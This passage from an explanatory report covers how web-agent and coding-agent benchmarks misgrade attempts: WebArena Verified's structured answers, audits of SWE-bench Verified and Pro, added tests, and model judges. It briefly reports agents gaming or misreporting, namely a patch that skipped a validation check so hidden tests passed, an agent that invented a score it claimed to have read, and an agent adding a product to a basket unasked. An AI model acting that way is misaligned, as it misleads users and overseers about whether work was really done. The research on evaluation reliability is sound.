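The second agent wrote Orwell's title as "1984", a common form, so its failure is a false negative. The third did not separate the single recommendations from the rest and passed only because its long list contained all three titles, so its pass is a false positive. An agent that answered *Dune Messiah* instead of *Dune* would also pass, because the longer title contains the shorter one. A stricter check that required the whole reply to match the reference would reject the long list, but it would also reject a correct reply that added the authors' names. A model judge would probably accept "1984", but it might make other mistakes.

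### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix such problems without using a model judge. The team went through all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. They kept the original websites but redesigned the way an agent reports its result. Instead of a free-form message, the agent returns a structured answer. For the invented book list, it would look like this:

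```
{
  "task_type": "RETRIEVE",
  "status": "SUCCESS",
  "retrieved_data": ["Nineteen Eighty-Four", "Dune",
                     "The Left Hand of Darkness"],
  "error_details": null
}
```

In the first field, the agent states whether it retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page. This catches some cases where the agent misunderstood the task. The documentation for the public release of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that should report some data but only opens the page where the data appear. The original check passed the agent because it had reached the right page, but the new check fails it because it hasn't retrieved anything.

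The grader then compares the data according to their type. In one task, the agent has to report the number of successful orders for each month from January to May. The grader converts "Jan", "January" and "january" to the same form before comparing them, and it treats the counts as numbers. It has similar rules for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. Book titles have no standard form, so a task with the answer "1984" would still need either an accepted alternative in the reference or an instruction to copy titles exactly as they appear in the posts.

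For tasks that change something, El Hattami and colleagues check the state behind the website rather than what a page displays. In the public release, the grader uses a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, which shows the address of each request, whether the browser was fetching or submitting something, and the status code the site returned. For example, to verify that an agent has opened its user's to-do list, the grader checks for a request to that page. This doesn't depend on the position or name of a button, so a new page layout won't necessarily break the check. Researchers can also correct a check and regrade old attempts without restarting the websites. A recording is less direct than a database query, however, because some sites return a success code even when the page reports an error in the form.

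The team also selected a harder subset, WebArena Verified Hard, to save time and money. It had 137 tasks in the paper but has 258 in the public release, so a score on it is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

### Tasks that are impossible on purpose

Users sometimes ask for things that a website cannot provide. WebArena includes tasks of this kind, such as finding the phone number of a shop that does not list one. The expected answer is "N/A", and an agent that invents a number fails.

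Zhou and colleagues found that it matters a great deal whether the agent knows that such tasks exist. They ran GPT-4 with and without an instruction to stop if it believed that a task was impossible:

| | Impossible tasks | Possible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 77.8% | 8.6% | 11.7% |
| Without it | 44.4% | 13.0% | 14.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-4 recognised more of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones. The model dates from 2023, but any agent can be too quick or too slow to give up, and the overall score doesn't show which. The percentages imply that about 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible, so a program that always answered "N/A" would score roughly 4% without opening a page. Separate success rates for possible and impossible tasks would show that it failed every possible one.

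An agent that answers "N/A" also gives no reason. In WebArena Verified, the agent has to choose a status code, for instance to report that it could not find something, that it lacks permission or that the site does not allow the action. The grader can now detect when an agent has misunderstood the situation and reports missing permissions for an item that does not exist. The code still does not prove that the agent searched properly. In one WebArena-Pro task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish a page called "my summer vacation" in a note-taking application. It concluded that the page did not exist and stopped, while the other agents found and published it. If the page really had been missing, the same brief search would have passed, unless the grader also checked where the agent had looked.

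On live sites, designers can rarely be sure that information does not exist anywhere. AssistantBench has no deliberately impossible questions, but an agent may decline to answer, in which case it scores zero, as it would for a completely wrong answer. Yoran and colleagues therefore also report how often each agent answers and how accurate it is when it does, which shows whether a low score comes from declining to answer or from answering wrongly.

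### Repeatable or realistic

Copied sites give every agent the same products, posts and prices. They also let an agent buy things, delete reviews and send messages without affecting anyone. But building a convincing copy takes a lot of work, so even WebArena-Pro has only 20 sites, compared with 136 live sites in Online-Mind2Web. The copies also become dated, because a shop that looked modern in 2023 will look the same in 2030, while real shops will have moved their menus and added new kinds of pop-up.

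*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests how much a site's design affects agents. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate different eras of web design but keep the same tasks and underlying data. Agents that work from images of the page were vulnerable to the design changes, and agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version. The experiments used openly available models, so the strongest commercial agents may cope better. Still, a high score on one fixed version of a site does not show that an agent can handle a redesign.

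Live sites avoid this problem, but two agents tested a month apart may face different pages. Some sites block automated visitors. In one AssistantBench attempt that Dong and colleagues examined, the agent was looking for a place to eat when one search engine returned an error and another required a CAPTCHA. Expected answers also go out of date, so somebody has to keep checking them. Xue and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the suite usable but changes its content over time.

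Live suites are less realistic in one respect, because their designers usually avoid logins and purchases so that tests don't repeatedly place real orders. Live tasks therefore mostly involve finding and comparing information, and evaluators use copied sites to test whether an agent can safely change something.

### Scores in 2026 and longer tasks

In WebArena-Pro, an agent may take at most 50 browser actions per task. An earlier conference abstract for the paper gave a best result of 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the November 2026 version, GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code tie for first place at 62.3%. Kimi 3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached 60.7% in the OpenCode scaffold.

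Better models account for only part of the increase. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are coding scaffolds, which also let the model run commands and edit files. In the simpler browser scaffold that Kerboua and colleagues used for comparison, no model scored above 30.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% there and 48.0% in OpenCode.

Tasks that involve several sites are harder. Claude Code solved 65.7% of single-site tasks and 55.2% of multi-site tasks. Some failed attempts were nearly complete. In one, an agent collected all the details for a sales order from two other applications and entered them, but reached its 50-action limit before saving. In another, Codex wrote six files on its own machine but did not finish creating them in the online folder where the user wanted them.

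In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) test agents on longer tasks on the live web. They collected browsing histories from volunteers, used GPT-5.4 to combine related activities into larger tasks, and added others that they or the model wrote. One of the 200 tasks is to make a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York, with details and links, and leave each surgeon's profile page open in its own tab. Each task has about six requirements, which a model judge checks separately.

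The instructions average 272 words, much longer than most people's requests, partly because of how the tasks are graded. GPT-5.4 rewrote the tasks to name specific sites and to ask for visible evidence that the judge can look for in the screenshots, such as open tabs or items in a shopping basket. The requirements in SWE-bench Pro are long for a similar reason.

With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in 44.5% of the tasks. It did so in 97.8% of the easy tasks but only 11.0% of the hard ones, which make up more than half of the suite. These results date from April 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The agents had particular trouble with tasks that have many parallel parts. Both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got stuck collecting the game schedules when asked to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, and they met none of the requirements.

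The step limit affects some of these scores more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 used all 100 steps in 39% of the *Odysseys* tasks, and it completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200. In WebArena-Pro, 52% of failed attempts with the simple browser scaffold reached the 50-step limit, compared with only 14.5% of those with the coding scaffolds. Most failed attempts with the coding scaffolds ended because the agent stopped too early or believed it had finished.

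## How often do hidden tests misjudge a code change?

Programmers write the tests for a pull request to check one particular change, but a benchmark uses the same tests to judge changes those programmers never saw. The tests can therefore fail a correct change that differs from the original, or pass an incorrect one because they don't check for its errors. Since 2025, several teams have tried to measure how often this happens. Their estimates vary widely, partly because the teams count different things.

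### Four kinds of fault

Hidden tests can be too strict. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551, a user asks that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code take account of type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the task never mentions the name, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name still fails. Jimenez and colleagues had a filter for such tasks, and three developers reviewed each task for SWE-bench Verified, but neither step removed this one.

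The prompt can also leave out something that the tests check. The task sympy-18199 describes a function in a mathematics library that finds the roots of equations in modular arithmetic but misses the root zero in certain cases. The original pull request fixed that issue and two others, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. *PAIChecker* (2026) reports 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the pull request resolves several issues but the task describes only one. In 68 of the 500 tasks, the pull request and the issue do not match in some way.

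Other tests check too little. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes another task from the same library, sympy-22714. When automatic simplification is off, creating the point (1, 2) fails with an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The gold patch corrects the faulty check. An agent called CodeStory instead made the library skip the check whenever simplification is off. The error disappeared and the hidden tests passed, but with this patch the library also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

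Finally, the prompt can mislead the agent, or the tests can require a wrong result. One SWE-bench Pro task comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Its rules can check whether a value is or isn't in a list. The programmer who added the "is not one of" check accidentally made it behave like "is one of". The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. They check whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, and the required answer is "false". To pass, an agent has to repeat the original programmer's mistake instead of following the instructions.

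### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict about how the agent wrote its solution in 49 tasks and checked for functions that the description did not mention in 26. The other seven tasks had other faults.

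The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI looked where faults were most likely, since an unfair test is one reason why a model keeps failing. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a sample chosen for its failures can show how an evaluation goes wrong, but a rate for the whole benchmark requires a representative sample. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, or about 16%.

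The real share is probably higher. Because o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, few of them are likely to have tests that reject most correct solutions. But some may have tests that are too lax, which would let o3 pass consistently and so keep those tasks out of the audit.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks. They gave two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable fix written from the description alone would pass. They flagged a task when both judges thought some correct fixes would fail. In a trial on tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

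The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. One of these tasks is to stop a Django date selector from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the selector to return the exact text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

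The 30 best public submissions solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for those tasks and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. They accepted a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the gold patch and earlier successful patches still passed. Of the regraded patches, 61% passed.

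Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

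If every regraded pass were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit because they inspected only a few patches. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the check was not fully independent.

A simpler remedy is to drop the suspect tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent that flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without access to OpenAI's findings. When they left out every flagged task, average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9%. The increase alone does not prove that the tasks were faulty, since removing any group of tasks that models often fail also raises the average.

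### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it retracted that recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and previous attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents inspected each repository, ran tests and studied why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
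- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the result as about 30%. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February, but it assumes that the 445 tasks the filter did not flag are sound.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that passes almost everything produces few failed attempts.

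The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks, because passing only sound ones could not give a score much above 70%. Its score corresponds to about 587 tasks. By the agent-assisted count, only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were.

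Lax tests can explain only some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agent-assisted review and about 69 according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the review's count, or 36 by the engineers' count. In these other tasks, it may have guessed a missing detail, worked it out from the surrounding code, or known the original fix.

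If a task's tests are too strict, an agent may still pass by making the same arbitrary choice as the original programmer, so a broken task doesn't always lower the score.

### Datacurve's check of individual verdicts

Counting faulty tasks does not show how many verdicts are wrong, because a faulty test can still give the right verdict on most patches. In May 2026, Datacurve tried to measure the error rate directly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A model judge then assessed whether each patch solved the problem.

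| | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

In one false negative, the original programmer had reorganised a small internal function. The agent put the same logic directly where the program used it, which was legitimate, but the tests failed because they could not import the function.

These percentages fit the reported overall error rate only if both are shares of all attempts. Datacurve's website gives "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", which could be shares of all attempts or of only the incorrect and correct ones. VentureBeat writes that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time, which suggests a share of the correct attempts. But the article also reports wrong verdicts on about a third of all attempts. If the tests misjudged 24% of correct attempts and 8.5% of incorrect ones, the overall error rate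 would be between those two numbers. As shares of all attempts, they add up to 32.5%.

The figures are therefore probably shares of all attempts, which makes the tests look worse. If half of all attempts passed, 65.5% would be correct (41.5% that passed and 24% that failed). The tests would then have failed 37% of the correct attempts (24 out of 65.5) and passed 25% of the incorrect ones (8.5 out of 34.5).

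On either reading, the 24% cannot apply to every agent, because the best model scored 80.3%. If the tests wrongly fail 24% of all attempts, no agent can score above 76%. The same limit holds if they wrongly fail 24% of correct attempts, because even a perfect agent would score only 76%. The tests may have misjudged attempts at the 30 sampled tasks more often than average, or stronger models may be better at producing what the tests require.

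Datacurve published these results to launch a competing benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in them. The verdicts it treats as correct come from a model judge, not from engineers. But it released its tasks and trajectories, so others can check them.

June Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, made one such check within days by running each of the 113 reference solutions through its own grader, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software that the harness requires. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run again one at a time. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test, or a change in the environment since Datacurve built the benchmark. The check did not test how the graders score other correct solutions, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 1.1%. Kim's count may not apply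 to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Datacurve now also distributes.

### What happens when researchers add tests

Researchers measure how often tests are too lax by taking patches that have already passed and testing them more thoroughly. Wang, Pradel and Liu did this with 877 patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The official harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the patches failed.

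They then had a model write tests that would pass with either the agent's patch or the gold patch and fail with the other, to reveal differences in behaviour. They found differences in 260 of the 877 patches. But a different result is not necessarily wrong, especially if nobody has said what the program should do with that input. They examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. If the 22 are typical, about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect and the agents' scores are about six points too high.

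In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. One agent's patch removed the gaps from the x and y values separately and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test, in which both lists had gaps, but failed a new one in which only the x values had a gap.

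They also found that the harness sometimes extracted test results incorrectly from its text log. When an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment as a test name. Fixing this exposed 79 incorrect patches in SWE-bench Verified that the harness had passed. The fix and the new tests together turned 169 passes into failures and changed 11 positions on the leaderboard.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively. They first had a model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests did not reach. Then they had it write plausible but wrong patches, and add new tests to catch any that passed. When they applied both the UTBoost tests and their own to the passing patches of the top 30 agents, the results were very different:

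| Additional tests | Passing patches checked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| UTBoost | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

With the SWE-ABS tests, the average score fell by 14.6 percentage points, and the agent that had ranked first fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the average fell by 16.5 points, so lax tests may be more common in that benchmark than OpenAI's reviewers thought. However, the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

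Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches omit this step, so they fail if the password was entered as a number. The original tests use only text passwords. The 25 patches are wrong only if numeric passwords should work, and developers could reasonably disagree about that.

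The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 whose tests required something specific to the gold patch. They corrected those tests before producing the final figures. Leaving the 53 tasks out instead would have reduced the number of rejected patches to 1,683. The researchers call 53 out of 500 a false negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

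That share can be large. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well agents' own tests separate other agents' correct patches from wrong ones. The setup that caught the most wrong patches (88.6%) accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. The SWE-ABS tests drew on the gold patch and a manual review, so they are probably much better. Still, every new test may enforce another detail that the prompt never mentions.

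In experiments on SWE-bench Verified, loosening strict tests raised the leading agents' scores by up to 12 points, and adding tests lowered them by an average of 14.6 points. The two effects may roughly cancel on average, but not necessarily for a particular agent.

### How errors affect comparisons

Write p for an agent's true success rate, and FN and FP for the shares of its correct and incorrect attempts that get the wrong verdict. The formula for a score with grading errors can then be rearranged:

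observed score = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + p(1 − FN − FP).

The second form shows that each additional point of true success raises the score by only 1 − FN − FP points. If two agents have the same error rates, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by this factor.

Suppose one agent truly solves 80% of the tasks and another 70%. If Datacurve's figures are shares of correct and incorrect attempts, the tests reject 24% of correct attempts and accept 8.5% of incorrect ones. The agents then score 62.5% and about 55.8%. The true gap of 10 points is multiplied by 1 − 0.24 − 0.085 = 0.675 and shrinks to 6.75 points. Under the other reading, the error rates are 37% and 25%, so the factor is about 0.38 and the gap is less than four points.

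Small gaps between agents' scores are hard to distinguish from chance. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared each of the top 30 submissions on SWE-bench Verified with the next one down. The typical difference was a single task, and none of the 29 differences was statistically significant. The SWE-ABS tests changed the position of all 30 agents, but many were so close together that a few different verdicts would have been enough to move them.

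As long as two agents have the same error rates and FN + FP is below 1, the better agent can be expected to score higher, although chance may still reverse the order in a single run. A systematic reversal requires different error rates. Here is an invented example:

| | True success rate | FN | FP | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 25% | 5% | 61% |
| Agent B | 70% | 10% | 20% | 69% |

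Agent A often writes correct solutions that the tests reject. Agent B stays closer to what the original programmer would have done, and more of its incorrect solutions pass. As a result, B scores eight points higher even though A solves more tasks.

The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, lost 16.6 points under the SWE-ABS tests and fell to fifth place. The second-place agent, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, lost 12 points and moved up to first. If the new verdicts are right, more of TRAE's passes were false positives than live-SWE-agent's.

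Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true success rate:

p = (observed score − FP) / (1 − FN − FP).

Statisticians have long used this correction for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. With the first pair of error rates, it turns a score of 62.5% back into 80%. But the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies any mistake in the inputs. With the higher pair of rates, a one-point error in the observed score becomes an error of about 2.6 points in the estimate.

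The error rates also have to be accurate for each agent being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting different models with the same measured rates can favour the wrong model if those rates do not hold for all of them. In the invented example, applying A's error rates to both agents would give the correct 80% for A but about 91% for B, whose true success rate is 70%.

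## How often do web checkers and model judges misjudge an attempt?

Web graders produce both false positives and false negatives, as hidden tests do, but researchers have mostly studied the two errors separately. Audits of scripted checks have mainly examined failed attempts, which can reveal false negatives and broken tasks but not false positives. Studies of model judges also examine passes, and false positives were the larger problem with older judges.

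### Second looks at failed attempts

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that five suites had scored as failures. Four of the suites test web agents, and the fifth, OSWorld, tests agents on desktop software. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each read the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots and decided whether it had really failed. Two groups of people then judged 104 attempts without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46, Dong and colleagues kept the models' shared verdict.

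They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was broken.

| Suite | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
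| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's string matching rejected five correct answers, including the list of book recommendations. In AssistantBench, the agents ran into obstacles on the live web, such as search engines that no longer worked or required a CAPTCHA. WorkArena checks particular fields in ServiceNow's records, so an unexpected but correct answer is less likely.

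The samples are too small to rank the suites. Dong and colleagues' method for calculating their overall margin of error gives a range of about 10% to 42% for WebArena, and up to 14% for WorkArena. The annotators also disagreed. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group 13.5%, and the other human group 20.2%. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

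The web attempts come from agents with older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The better the agent, the larger the share of its recorded failures that are false negatives, meaning correct attempts the checker marked as failed. Suppose a checker fails 20% of correct attempts and passes no incorrect ones. An agent that truly completes 30 of 100 tasks then has 76 recorded failures, of which six (8%) are false negatives. An agent that completes 80 has 36, of which 16 (44%) are false negatives. The share could therefore be higher for current agents, unless they are also better at giving answers in the form the checker expects.

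In a later audit with a newer model, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a subset of 165 WebArena tasks and had people review the failures. They changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements, and did not accept the agent's own claims as proof. The agent was limited to 15 or 25 actions per run, and in half of the runs it also received a written guide to the sites.

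| Setting | Tasks passed by the checker | Tasks passed after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 | 61 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 |
| 25 actions, with guide | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 failures (10%), which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If all the original passes were correct, the checker had marked 16% to 25% of the correct attempts as failures.

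These errors can distort a comparison even when the model stays the same. Without the guide, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions appeared to make the agent worse, because its passes fell from 49 to 43. After the review, the difference shrank to one task. Gan and colleagues found that agents sometimes reached a valid result and then ended the attempt in a way the checker did not accept. An agent with more actions left may have more chances to do this.

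The audits show that scripted checks miss real successes, but neither team reviewed the attempts that passed. False positives among those attempts could offset some of the missed successes, so the audits don't show whether the scores are too low overall.

### What the WebArena repairs achieved

The clearer instructions and corrected checks in WebArena Verified reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent that ServiceNow's researchers tested. The effect could differ for other agents, depending on how they phrase their answers.

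ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes two ways to check answers with a script when they used to need a language model. One is to specify the answer's format in the instruction, and the other is to ask for something more definite. Either way, the agent receives a more precise request than most users would write, much as in SWE-bench Pro.

Some of the repairs prevent false positives. In a navigation task, for example, an agent might run out of steps while it happens to be on the right page. The old check would pass it, even though it never recognised that it had finished. The new check also requires the agent to report success.

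ServiceNow also changed how it averages results, because many WebArena tasks share a template and one faulty check can recur in all of them. It now averages the tasks within each template first and then averages the templates, so a template with many variants no longer counts for more than the others.

Better checks cannot help when part of the environment is missing. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, used only 789 of the 812 tasks in October 2026 because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 would not download.

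### What a model judge reads

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three model judges for tasks without a stored answer: WebVoyager's judge, Online-Mind2Web's WebJudge, and the paper's own Universal Verifier, developed at Microsoft. Each judge reads different evidence from the attempt.

| | WebVoyager judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
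|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | All, or the last 30 if there are more | Those most relevant to the task | Those most relevant to each criterion |
| List of the agent's actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's final reply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scored criteria for each task | No | No | Yes |

The information a judge receives affects which errors it is likely to make. The WebVoyager judge receives the agent's reply but not its actions, so a confident false claim can cause a wrong verdict. WebJudge avoids this by leaving out the reply, but it may then pass an agent that finds the right information and never gives it to the user. A judge that receives every screenshot at once can overlook the one that matters.

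AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025) tests model judges on 1,302 expert-labeled attempts from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and a harder version of WorkArena. According to Rosset and colleagues, no model judge in that study had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed were actually failures.

When most attempts fail, a judge can have low precision even if it rejects most of the bad ones. The experts labelled only 356 of the 1,302 attempts as successes. A judge that passed 80% of these and 15% of the 946 failures would have about 285 correct passes and 142 wrong ones, for a precision of 67%.

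The expert labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 attempts that the AgentRewardBench annotators had marked as successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The Universal Verifier divides the judgment into steps, most of which are separate calls to a language model:

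1. It writes a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, based only on the task. In an early version, one call both wrote and scored the criteria, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the best few for each one. A screen that appeared briefly in the middle of a long attempt can therefore still count.
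3. It scores the criteria twice, first from the text record of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two can reveal an invented claim. One agent reported that an image-captioning method had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had visited gave 2.8%.
4. It looks for side effects that the criteria did not anticipate. One agent only had to compare delivery options for a car part, but it also put the part in the shopping basket.
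5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
6. It classifies the agent's errors and identifies where they happened.

Much of the work went into the first step, writing the criteria, because mistakes there affect every later step. For example, one task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket prices and links, which the user had not asked for. The agent earned five of nine points and failed. With the improved criteria, the same attempt earned five of six points and passed.

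The verifier is also meant to penalise each mistake only once. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for the net worth, because it reported the correct figure for Timberlake. Some criteria are conditional. For example, if a task asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and there is no such flight, the verifier drops that criterion.

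The points produce a process score:

process score = points earned ÷ points available on the criteria that apply.

The outcome is a separate verdict of success or failure. It can differ from the process score when something outside the agent's control, such as a CAPTCHA, a login page or a sold-out product, prevents it from finishing the task. If the shop in the kettle example blocked the agent at the checkout and the agent reported this, the agent could receive full marks for process but would still fail on outcome, because the user has no kettle. If it instead chose the wrong kettle or gave up after one search, it would lose process points as well as failing on outcome. An attempt like those that Dong and colleagues found in AssistantBench would still count as a failure, but the report would show that the agent was not to blame.

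### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. The simplest measure, the percentage of matching verdicts, can be misleading when most attempts have the same result. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) provides a convenient example, in which GPT-4.1-mini and human annotators graded the same 50 answers from web agents:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
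|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 6 | 1 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 1 | 42 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on 48 of the 50 answers (96%), but a program that rejected every answer would have agreed on 43 (86%).

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here the judge and the annotators each accepted 14% of the answers and rejected 86%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.14 × 0.14 of the answers and both reject 0.86 × 0.86, so pₑ is about 0.76. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the program that rejects everything scores 0.

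Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, so the two error rates are worth reporting alongside it. In this example, the judge wrongly passed 1 of 43 incorrect answers (2%) and wrongly failed 1 of 7 correct ones (14%).

### How well the three judges did

Rosset and colleagues compared the judges on CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark made up of two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Their own annotators labelled 140 attempts, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The results for outcome verdicts are below, where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates.

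| Judge and its model | κ, 140 attempts | FP | FN | κ, 106 attempts | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
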